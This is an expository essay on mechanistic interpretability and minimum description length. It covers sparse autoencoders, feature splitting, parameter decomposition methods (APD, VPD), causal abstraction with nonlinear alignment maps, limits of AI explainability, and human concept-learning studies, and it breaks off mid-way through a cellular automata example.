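A short code can be impossible to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues added a requirement they call independent additivity. It says that the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue" and "ball" add up to "big blue ball". Without it, a reader might need a special rule for each pair of latents, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, far too many to learn. Ordinary sparse autoencoders are compatible with the requirement because they reconstruct activations by summing the latents' contributions.

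This requirement strongly affects which latents count as units. Suppose 10% of inputs are blue and 10% are square. A dictionary could have two latents, "blue" and "square", and use both for a blue square, or it could have three, "blue but not square", "square but not blue" and "blue square", and use at most one for any input. The table compares the two dictionaries when each latent has its own code for "present" or "absent".

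| Share of inputs that are blue squares | Active latents on average, with two or three latents | Bits per input, with two or three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (colour and shape are independent) | 0.20 or 0.19 | 0.938 or 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 or 0.15 | 0.938 or 0.859 |

Giving blue squares their own latent always reduces the number of active latents, even when colour and shape are independent, but it reduces the number of bits only when blue squares are common enough.

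But the two dictionaries carry the same information. If the code for one latent could depend on the others, both dictionaries would take 0.938 bits per input in the first case and 0.848 in the second. The additivity rule for Kolmogorov complexity led to a similar result, since dividing a set by a short rule added only a constant to its description. The dictionaries differ in description length here only because each latent is encoded on its own, so the choice between them depends on the requirement that we can understand latents separately.

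Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one exception, for latents in a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so a code needs to specify whether an input is a bird only if the input is an animal. If 20% of inputs are animals and 5% are birds, separate latents for birds and other animals take 0.896 bits per input, while the hierarchical code takes 0.884. But a bird activates two latents in the hierarchy instead of one, so training for sparsity alone would never produce it.

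### Latents made of other latents

Mechanistic interpretability researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders yield such features, meaning units that are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller ones).

To test completeness, researchers moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder was incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder for GPT-2, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Other latents duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already covered. Some of these resembled several of its latents at once, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

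Researchers tested whether a sparse autoencoder's 49,152 latents were atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on their directions. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the explanations of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

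These entries work together like the conditions for a big red rectangle, so we should compare the breakdown with K-composition, the division of a set into overlapping conditions at no extra length. By that standard, the breakdown is incomplete, because the second autoencoder explained 55% of the variation in the directions, and "famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck. But four entries take only about 73 bits to state, while a direction of 768 numbers takes about 6,100 at 8 bits each. Whether "Einstein" is one part or several therefore depends, again, on how much error we accept.

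Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. They are unsure whether any units meet all three conditions. They worked with only two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries.

### Splitting the weights instead

A sparse autoencoder describes what a network has computed, but not the weights that computed it. Braun and colleagues proposed dividing up the weights instead, using a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers and expresses it as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, one component should contain the adjustments to the weights that store it, however many layers they involve.

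Braun and colleagues derived three requirements from the principle of minimum description length. The components should add up to the original weights, which they call faithfulness. Any one input should require as few components as possible. Each component should also be simple, which they measure by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one is the product of one column of numbers and one row, so a 768-by-768 matrix of rank one can be specified with 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), describes rank as a proxy for description length.

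They also discuss "cat or car", a counterpart of redow (the variable "red or yellow"). If any function of the input can be a feature, "cat or car" is as good a feature as "cat". They expect their method to give one component for cats and another for cars, unless the network has machinery dedicated to "cat or car". Lemeire and Buijsman make a similar exception for "something stimulating" when the pigeon's brain has a single signal for it.

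APD worked on small networks whose computations the researchers already knew. In one, 50 neurons in two layers computed 100 simple functions, and most components matched one function each. But some covered two, so even here APD sometimes produced something like redow. APD also needed careful tuning, and each component took as much memory as the whole network, which made the method impractical for language models.

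### The lookup table

Braun and colleagues argued that APD could not suffer from feature splitting. A sparse autoencoder can always add narrower latents, but APD's parameter components must sum to the original weights, so adding extra ones would make the sum wrong.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a counterexample to this argument. For every input in the training data, we can invent a component that produces the right output for that input alone, and label it as necessary for that input and unnecessary for all others. These components won't add up to the original weights, but we can add one more that makes up the difference and label it as unnecessary for every input. The components now add up to the original weights, and each input needs only one of them. Yet the result is a lookup table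 that we could have written without examining the network.

A stricter rule about unnecessary components excludes the lookup table. Under this rule, we must be able to remove them in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In the lookup table, we can remove all of them at once, but if we leave a few hundred in place, they add weights unrelated to the input and ruin the output.

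The rule also helps with a problem in the definition of K-decomposability, under which red decomposed because a short instruction could cut it in half. Suppose a network has one component for red. To replace it with components for the lower and upper halves, we would have to divide its weights so that the part for each half made no difference to colours in the other. This is possible only if the network's weights already treat the halves separately, so a short rule for dividing the inputs is no longer enough.

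### Ten thousand subcomponents

Checking every combination of removals is impossible when there are thousands of components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests random combinations instead, and breaks each matrix into rank-one pieces to save memory. Bushnaq and colleagues found that random tests miss the worst cases, so they added an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and they call the rank-one pieces subcomponents. A separate network learns to estimate how necessary each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

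VPD also has a penalty that discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs. A subcomponent that is necessary at *n* positions adds about *n* log(1 + *n*) to the penalty. One that is necessary at 1,000 positions adds 9,967, while two that are each necessary at 500 positions add a total of 8,969. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that small errors in a frequently used subcomponent do more damage, so its numbers need more bits. However, they chose the penalty largely because it worked, and they are not confident that it is the best one.

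VPD was applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it used 9,972. On average, 205 were necessary at each position, or about 2% of those in use. Naming 205 items out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits. Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another responds to the opening tokens of emoticons.

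With just the necessary subcomponents kept, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. So the 205 subcomponents give a useful but incomplete account of what the network does at each position.

A more serious weakness appears when the adversary removes subcomponents that VPD has labelled unnecessary. The table shows how much the model's predictions then change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change).

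| Steps of search by the adversary | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8 (assuming the usual natural logarithms). After 160 steps, the damaged model's divergence is far higher. Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, which the stricter rule was supposed to prevent.

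Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness but think that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a network with superposition, each unused computation adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. An adversary could remove only the computations whose noise is negative, and the remaining noise would add up to a large total even though each computation contributes little. They suggest testing the removals that somebody would want to make, such as erasing a model's knowledge of biology. They have no general answer to how much robustness is enough.

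### Does VPD avoid feature splitting?

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter definition of "in use" than the one that gave 9,972. For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input. The number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

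They also looked for direct signs of splitting by comparing each part in a small version with the parts in a version eight times larger. Two parts matched if their output directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In a transcoder with about 4,000 latents per layer, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger version, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

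The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because many VPD subcomponents may have had no match in the larger version and so could not have had two. Even when the researchers repeated VPD at the same size with different random starting values, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest counterpart in another run was only 0.48, just below the threshold for a match. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81 or 0.61, depending on the type. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD does not keep splitting its parts as the available number grows.

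### When to merge two subcomponents

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but one computation may involve several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group subcomponents into larger components, and they use description length to decide which ones to merge. Suppose there are *k* groups. Group *i* is necessary at *s*ᵢ positions (those where at least one of its members is necessary) and contains *r*ᵢ rank-one matrices. The total cost is

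Σ *s*ᵢ (log *k* + α*r*ᵢ)

Each time a group is necessary, we add log *k* bits to name it and α bits for each matrix in it. Counting the bits for names suits someone who has the whole dictionary and wants to follow the network across many texts. Counting the bits for matrices suits someone who wants to understand a single output and has to look at every matrix involved. The number α sets how much weight the matrices get relative to the names.

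Take two subcomponents that are each necessary at *s* positions, and let *co* be the share of those positions at which the other is necessary too. Kept apart, they cost

2*s* (log *k* + α)

As a group, they are necessary at *s*(2 − *co*) positions, because the shared positions count only once, but each use now involves two matrices. If *k* is large enough to ignore the loss of one group, the cost is

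*s* (2 − *co*)(log *k* + 2α)

Merging is cheaper if this is smaller than the cost of keeping them apart, which simplifies to

α < [*co* / (1 − *co*)] × (log *k*) / 2

This is the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues give. (Their printed formula for the change in cost uses the symbol for the number of shared positions where the number of positions for the merged group belongs. The threshold follows only with the latter.)

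With 10,000 groups, (log *k*)/2 is about 6.6. If α is 1, pairs merge when they occur together more than about 13% of the time. If α is 10, the threshold is about 60%. Whether two subcomponents count as one part therefore depends on α, an exchange rate that somebody has to choose. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully. They rarely used the groups, because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

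The loss of one group matters when α is small. Having one group fewer makes every name in the dictionary very slightly shorter, and with 205 names per position, the saving adds up. For a pair of average frequency, it comes to about 1.44 bits for each position at which one member is necessary. The last column of the table includes this saving.

| α | Must occur together, by the simplified threshold | With the shorter names, for a pair of average frequency |
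|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | Merge even if never together |
| 1 | 13% | 4% |
| 10 | 60% | 56% |
| 100 | 94% | 93% |

Suppose a network has one subcomponent for red and another for yellow, each necessary at 1% of positions and never at the same one. The simplified threshold keeps them separate at any positive α. Under the full description length, merging them at α = 1 adds 0.020 bits per position for the extra matrices but saves 0.030 bits on names, so they merge into one group for "redow" (red or yellow). At α = 10, the extra matrices add 0.2 bits, so the two stay separate. The merger at α = 1 results from giving every group a name of the same length. If rare groups had longer names, as in most practical codes, removing a rare group would hardly shorten the other groups' names.

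Brightness is also sensitive to α. A network might use three subcomponents to detect high intensities of red, green and blue. If the three intensities vary independently and "high" means the upper half of the scale, any two of the subcomponents occur together half the time, so they merge at α = 1 but not at α = 10. If the inputs were mostly pure colours, the subcomponents would occur together less often and might not merge even at α = 1.

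Extreme values of α give absurd results. If α is 0, the shortest description puts the entire network in a single group, since naming that group takes no bits. If the description instead had to include all of a matrix's numbers every time, a 768-by-768 matrix of rank one would take about 12,300 bits at 8 bits per number, and two subcomponents would merge only if they occurred together more than 99.9% of the time. A sensible α has to lie somewhere in between, but the MDL principle does not determine its value.

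### Which description should be short?

Bushnaq and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether their own method, VPD, shortens the right description. Sparse autoencoders are meant to give short descriptions of activations, and VPD is meant to give short descriptions of the weights that matter for an input. But someone who wants to understand a network wants a short description of the computation, including what the nonlinear functions do to their inputs. A short description of the weights may not provide this, because even a few weights can take part in a complicated computation.

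Braun and colleagues note that if two networks perform essentially the same computation, one in a single layer and the other across several, the second may have a higher rank and so count as more complex. Rank therefore depends on how the computation is spread across layers, much as the description of brightness depended on whether colours were given in HSV or RGB. Bushnaq and colleagues regard finding a principled measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity as an open problem.

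### Is there one true decomposition?

Treating a decomposition as defective because it changes with the dictionary size or with α assumes that a network has one true decomposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules. No level is the only correct one, and the most useful level depends on the purpose. Similarly, controlling a model's outputs may require different parts from detecting deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if one expected a unique answer, and different values of α could suit different readers.

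One reply is that levels in biology fit together, but competing dictionaries may not. Molecules make up cells, and a biologist can explain what a cell does by what its molecules do. Dozens of latents for the letter P need not correspond to any difference in what the network does in those contexts. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and this standard can exclude such cases. The lookup table fails it because it predicts nothing about a new input. So one can accept that a network has many good decompositions and still count some kinds of feature splitting as errors.

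APD mostly recovered the known computations in some small networks, and defenders of a unique answer can also point to this result. But researchers had trained those networks on separate simple functions, so there was an obvious list of parts to recover, and no such list exists for a language model.

The differences between repeated runs of VPD are hard to interpret for the same reason. Training may have got stuck in different places on the way to one best decomposition, or there may be no single best one. Neural networks learn well partly because many settings of the weights solve the same problem, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that there may likewise be many equally good decompositions. One could test this by checking whether runs that give different parts produce equally short and equally faithful decompositions. If they do, description length cannot be used to choose between them.

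Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across methods and runs. They cite evidence that separately trained sparse autoencoders can learn different individual features that occupy the same subspaces, meaning the sets of directions that combinations of the features can produce. Such a match would show, for instance, that a network uses a certain plane of directions, but not which directions in the plane to name, because a direction for red and a direction for yellow span the same plane as their sum and difference.

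## Whether a shorter explanation is accurate and understandable

Even if everyone agreed on a network's parts, a short description in terms of those parts could be wrong about what the network does. It could also be correct but impossible for a person to follow.

### What a simpler explanation gets wrong

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a function *g* that stands in for the model *f*. His complexity gap theorem shows that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a constant, the two functions give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*, so *K*(*f*) could not be larger than *K*(*g*).

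The theorem compares the explanation with the shortest program for the model, which may be far shorter than the stored model. A program of a few hundred bits may compute the same function as a network with a billion weights, in which case a short explanation can be exact. To show that a particular network has no short exact explanation, we would need to prove a lower bound on *K*(*f*), and Chaitin's result shows that such bounds can't be proved above a certain level.

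The theorem also doesn't apply to the explanations Lemeire and Buijsman have in mind. They ask for a sufficient condition, which doesn't have to reproduce all the model's outputs. "The pigeon pecked because the target was red" doesn't cover food or tickling, so it can be much simpler than a full account of the pigeon and still have no exceptions.

For explanations that do stand in for the whole model, the choice of error measure matters. Worst-case error is the largest distance between the explanation's output and the model's output on any input. Expected error is the average distance over inputs drawn from a probability distribution, such as the photographs that users upload. If the outputs are 0 and 1, a single disagreement makes the worst-case error 1, the same as if the explanation were wrong on every input. Rao's general lower bound on the worst-case error equals the smallest possible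 change to one output. If the outputs are real numbers, that change can be arbitrarily small, so the bound doesn't guarantee any minimum error above zero.

Rao also argues that any explanation simpler than the model has an expected error above zero. This fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000. For inputs up to 500, the model returns 1 for multiples of four and 0 for other numbers. Above 500, its answers are set by 500 coin tosses. *K*(*f*) is around 500 bits. But if only numbers up to 500 occur, the rule "multiple of four" takes a few dozen bits and has an expected error of zero.

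The proof mishandles inputs that never occur. It replaces *f* with a simpler function that agrees with *f* on the inputs that do occur. The next step is that this function plus some corrections would describe *f* in fewer than *K*(*f*) bits, which is impossible. But the corrections also take bits (about 500 in the example), so there is no contradiction. The result therefore requires either worst-case error or a distribution that gives every input a nonzero probability.

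Even with full coverage, the error can be negligible. If a network accepts all red images and fifty others that it has memorised, and those fifty make up one in a million of the images it receives, then the explanation "red" has an expected error of one in a million. This weakens Rao's conclusion that no set of regulations can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error. His conclusion follows only if the error grows with the gap between a model's complexity and the complexity people can understand, but his lower bound on the error stays the same however large that gap is.

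Short explanations of a model with no pattern do have large errors, though smaller ones than Rao states. He considers a function that assigns a random 0 or 1 to each of 2ⁿ inputs. According to his theorem, any explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − *n* bits is almost certainly wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. With *n* = 10, there are 1,024 inputs and the limit is roughly 1,000 bits. But a program of little more than 800 bits can store 800 of the answers and return 0 for the other 224 inputs. It will be wrong for about 112 inputs, or 11% of the total. In this example, Rao's proof works only for explanations of up to about 170 bits.

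### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many networks that output a number are less erratic than a random function, because a small change in the input changes the output only a little. A function is *L*-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance never changes the output by more than *L* times that distance. For such functions on *d* inputs between 0 and 1, Rao shows that an explanation with a worst-case error of at most δ needs no more than about

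(*L*/δ)*ᵈ* log (*L*/δ)

bits, up to a factor that depends on *d*. The construction cuts the space of inputs into small cubes and uses the model's output at the centre of each cube for the whole cube. If *L* is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, two inputs require 64 squares. Ten inputs require about 1.1 trillion cubes.

These are upper bounds, and a particular function may have a much shorter explanation. Rao also offers a lower bound, in which the error of any *k*-bit explanation is at least proportional to *L* × 2^(−*k*/*d*). This can't be true of every Lipschitz function, because the function that returns 0.5 for every input is *L*-Lipschitz for any *L*, and a tiny program reproduces it exactly. The proof assumes that the function varies as much as the Lipschitz condition allows, but the condition only sets a maximum. Even a correct bound of this form would not show exponential growth,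 because it would require only *d* log(*L*/δ) bits, ignoring constant factors, which is 33 bits for ten inputs.

Counting gives a lower bound on the length of an accurate explanation for most functions of a certain kind. With ten inputs, dividing each axis into four makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cubes. Each of these functions has either a bump 0.125 high or a dent 0.125 deep at the centre of each cube, with sides as steep as *L* = 1 allows. Any two differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cube, so no explanation can be within 0.1 of both. There are 2^1,048,576 such functions, so nearly all of them need explanations of about a million bits. So for most of these functions, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Whether a trained network is more like these functions or the constant function is an empirical question.

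If a full explanation is too long, one can explain the model's behaviour near a single input instead. This can't be harder, since any explanation of the whole model also works there. Rao states that the length of such a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood around the input. He thinks this justifies popular methods such as LIME, which fits a simple model around one input.

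But he proves it only for a radius of up to δ/*L*, or 0.1 in the example. Within that distance the output hardly changes, so a single number is enough. For larger neighbourhoods, he divides the ball into many small regions, each with its own value, and says that a program does not have to list these values. For a bumpy function, however, the program can only get the values by storing them. The proof therefore supports only explanations of the form "for inputs this close to yours, the output is about 0.7". Such an explanation is close to {*x*}, which covers only one input.

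A sufficient condition such as "the target is red" can cover inputs that are far apart in the input space. Two photographs of red targets can differ in thousands of pixels, yet both meet this short condition.

The distribution of inputs can also shorten an explanation. Rao gives the example of a model whose inputs are lists of 1,000 numbers that all lie close to a ten-dimensional surface. The exponent in the upper bound then falls from 1,000 to 10, but the explanation is not guaranteed to hold for inputs away from the surface.

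### The bits in the mapping

An explanation can match all of a network's outputs and still misdescribe how the network computes them. Researchers studying this computation usually look for causal abstraction, a correspondence between the network's activations and the variables of a simpler algorithm that still holds when they intervene on both.

Take sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave the key to", which should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name comes up again, and it outputs the other name. To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers do the following:

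1. They choose a base sentence and a source sentence, and run both the algorithm and the network on each.
2. In the algorithm, they replace the variable's value for the base sentence with its value for the source sentence. If the values differ, the predicted name changes.
3. In the network, they transform the activations into new coordinates with an alignment map. They copy the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable from the source run into the base run, transform the result back and let the network finish.
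4. They check whether the network now gives the name that the algorithm predicts. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually require the alignment map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, almost any algorithm for a task corresponds perfectly to almost any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons and layers for the algorithm's variables.

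These assumptions allow the map to do all the computation itself, as a kind of lookup table. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, a complicated enough map can recover the input from them. It can then assign the variable whatever value the algorithm gives it for that input. After a swap, the map can set the network's activations to some that produce the required name.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in experiments with Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes ranging from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a nonlinear map, untrained models with random weights reached 100% accuracy. The algorithm could also be aligned with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences, which suggests that the map had memorised names.

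We can see the problem if we include the map in the description length. A lookup table needs at least one bit for each input to record the variable's value. A map that reads the variable off a single direction in the space of 768 activations takes about 6,100 bits at 8 bits per number, no matter how many inputs there are. With more than about 6,100 inputs, the table is longer, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. If we count only the algorithm, which may take a few dozen bits, both explanations look equally short.

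Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the restriction to linear maps, there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same dispute arose earlier over probes, which are small models trained to read a property off a network's activations. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov responded in 2020 by evaluating probes by description length. Under this test, a more complex alignment map would be worthwhile only if it saved more bits in corrections than it added to the map's own description. But researchers would still have to choose a code for the maps. A code that gives linear maps short descriptions favours the hypothesis that networks represent properties as directions, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out.

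### Short mappings that mislead

Counting the map's bits excludes lookup tables, but some short maps are misleading too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. A coordinate that combines the two will pass the swap test, because copying its value from an input that differs in the property changes the output, even if the network itself never connects the property to the output.

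Their first case was deliberately absurd. In English, the subject's number determines whether the verb is "is" or "are", and its gender has no effect. Yet they could change the verb's number in a Pythia model by swapping the subject's gender, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

The second case was a plausible hypothesis about addition. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4 and carry a one. If a language model does the same, replacing the value of its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had used only rotations and failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. This time, the researchers used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two coordinates, and found a variable that passed the test. But when they deleted those two dimensions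 from the activations, the model still answered 98.8% of the problems correctly, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random dimensions also had almost no effect. The model can therefore add without the supposed variable, though it may still normally use it, since networks sometimes compensate for missing parts.

Description length does not help here, because the map is short. The same kind of map also found an apparently genuine feature, the number of the subject, which does determine the verb. For that feature, the unaltered singular and plural sentences were already in the regions where the model outputs singular and plural verbs, whereas the unaltered inputs for the parasitic features were all in a region where the output did not change, and the swap pushed them out of it. Distinguishing the cases required deletions and an examination of the geometry, much as Bushnaq and colleagues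 tested VPD's components by removing them.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even without misleading maps, several explanations may pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

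They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and interpreted each neuron in them as a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. In a second search, they started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under swaps. One algorithm computes "*A* or *B*" and "not both" and combines them with "and". The other computes "*B* but not *A*" and "*A* but not *B*" and combines them with "or". Both fitted perfectly, and they could be located in the network in 159 ways.

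Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the level of description fixed, so the argument by Williams and colleagues that different purposes call for different levels does not apply here. Most of the explanations from Méloux and colleagues are incompatible with each other, because they attribute different intermediate steps to the network or put the same steps in different neurons. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* likewise notes that the map between a given network and algorithm is not unique.

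As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks were tiny, and a full count is impossible for a language model. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

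Méloux and colleagues doubt that a preference for simplicity would solve the problem. In their experiments it did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether a candidate should lose to a completely different one because it has one more node. Their two algorithms differ little in length. Written with "and", "or" and "not", each mentions the inputs four times, and they differ by a single "not". If the code has a symbol for "not both", the difference grows to two symbols. One algorithm will usually be shorter in a given code, but a difference of one or two symbols is weak evidence about what happens inside a network.

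### When a shorter description is harder to understand

A short, accurate description may still use parts that mean nothing to the reader. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding together two lengths. Representation complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts of a network and how they fit together. Interpretation complexity is the number of bits needed to relate what the parts do to the reader's concepts. Their sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation of the network in human terms.

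They also require the explanation of each part to be accurate enough that someone who has only that explanation can reconstruct what the part does, within a chosen tolerance. This rules out explanations such as "a mathematical function", which is true of every part and so doesn't help reconstruct any particular one.

A compressive refinement rewrites the network as a different set of parts with the same overall behaviour and a lower representation complexity. By their parsimony criterion, it improves the explanation only if

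decrease in representation complexity ≥ increase in interpretation complexity

Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits to describe and its parts take another 300 to explain, for a total of 1,300. A refinement that changes these figures to 700 and 500 helps because it lowers the total to 1,200. If the parts instead took 700 bits to explain, the total would rise to 1,400, and the refinement would not help even though the description of the network would still be 300 bits shorter.

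In the small code for hues, stating "redow" (red or yellow) as two intervals took 32 bits, while a language with a word for it needed only 8. The word saves 24 bits each time it is used, but a reader who doesn't know it must first learn its definition, which takes 32 bits. It is therefore worth introducing only if it will be used at least twice.

Lowering an upper bound does not necessarily lower the quantity it bounds, so the best explanation in human terms may stay the same length when the sum falls. Gauderis and colleagues do not stress this limitation of the criterion. A more practical difficulty is that nobody knows how to measure interpretation complexity without asking people, because it depends on what the reader already knows. Most methods therefore reduce only the representation complexity, in the hope that interpretation complexity does not grow.

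This hope rests on an assumption that Gauderis and colleagues call the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It is roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system, as long as the knowledge behind it is not too complex. The idea is that a network succeeds at a task by using regularities in it, and people use many of the same regularities to think about the task. Compression that keeps only the important behaviour would then tend to leave parts that people recognise.

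Gauderis and colleagues build into the code the assumption that shorter descriptions are easier to understand. If the code gives short descriptions to the kinds of parts we expect people to find easy, such as parts that are rarely active, compression will favour those parts. They prove that every compressive refinement meets the criterion if the code ranks descriptions by how easily people understand them. This follows almost directly from the condition, because a shorter description is then never harder to understand, so the right-hand side of the inequality is never positive. Finding such a code is difficult and requires evidence about people. Gauderis and colleagues instead cite the practical success of methods that compress networks, which often produce parts that researchers recognise.

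### What people find easy to learn

Psychologists have tested whether concepts with short descriptions are easier to learn. The best-known study is Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000). Each concept was a set of objects that varied in three or four two-valued features, and Feldman tested 41 logically distinct types. Participants studied all the objects at once, sorted into examples and non-examples, and then classified them one at a time. Feldman measured a concept's complexity by the length of its shortest logical formula, counting each mention of a feature.

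People made more mistakes when the formula was longer. They did better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the concept. Formula length and labelling together accounted for about half of the variation in performance. Kolmogorov complexity does not easily explain the effect of the label, because reversing a test's answers adds only a small, fixed length to the program.

Feldman's measure also seemed to explain an older result. In 1961 Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins compared six types of concept. Each concept picks out four of the eight objects that can be formed from three two-valued features. Type I was easiest to learn, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equal, and type VI was hardest. The lengths Feldman calculated by an approximate method matched this order, but in 2006 Ronaldo Vigo found shorter formulas for some of the types, and the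 match disappeared. The table gives an example of each type, using objects that are red or yellow, square or round, and big or small. The last column shows the lengths if the language also has the connective "exactly one of".

| Type | Example | Feldman's length | Shortest with "and", "or", "not" | With "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | Red and square, or yellow and round | 4 | 4 | 2 |
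| III | Big and red, or small and square | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | At least two of red, square and big | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | Red but not a big square, or a big yellow square | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | An odd number of red, square and big | 10 | 10 | 3 |

With the correct lengths, the formulas for types II and III are equally long, although people learn type II faster. Type I still has the shortest formula and type VI the longest, so longer formulas still generally go with harder learning. But this depends on the language used to write the formulas. If "exactly one of" is a basic connective, type VI has a shorter formula than types III and IV, even though it is the hardest to learn. People also would not always find the shortest formula, since finding the errors in the earlier lengths took a better method of simplification.

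Since the choice of connectives matters so much, Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman tried to infer which connectives people use from their behaviour, in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). Participants saw sets of objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, and guessed which ones an unfamiliar word applied to. After each set they learned the right answers. The study used more than a hundred concepts, some of which depended only on an object's own features and others on how it compared with the rest of the set.

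The researchers then built models of a learner who prefers short formulas, each with a different set of basic operations, and compared the models' learning curves with people's. A single operation, "not both", is enough to express every combination of true and false, but people's answers fitted a richer set of connectives better. The best-fitting set also included quantifiers over objects ("every object", "some object") but not over properties of objects. A rich set can still make some operations longer to state than others, so "exactly one of" could be available without making type VI easy.

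Experiments like these could supply the code that Gauderis and colleagues need, and they give the idea of choosing a language to suit its user an empirical basis. But the participants could see each object's colour, shape and size at a glance, so the results concern how people combine variables they already have. They do not show how hard it would be to learn a new variable, such as a direction in a network's activations that matches no familiar word.

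### Structure that a limited observer can find

People also have limited time, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. Time-bounded complexity limits the running time but still counts noise and structure together. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues proposed, also limits the running time but counts only the structure, measured as the length of the best program for modelling the data within that limit. It leaves out the bits needed to encode the data with that program, because they look random to an observer with the same time limit.

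Finzi and colleagues compared three cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or 1 to each combination, so 8 bits specify a rule. The researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

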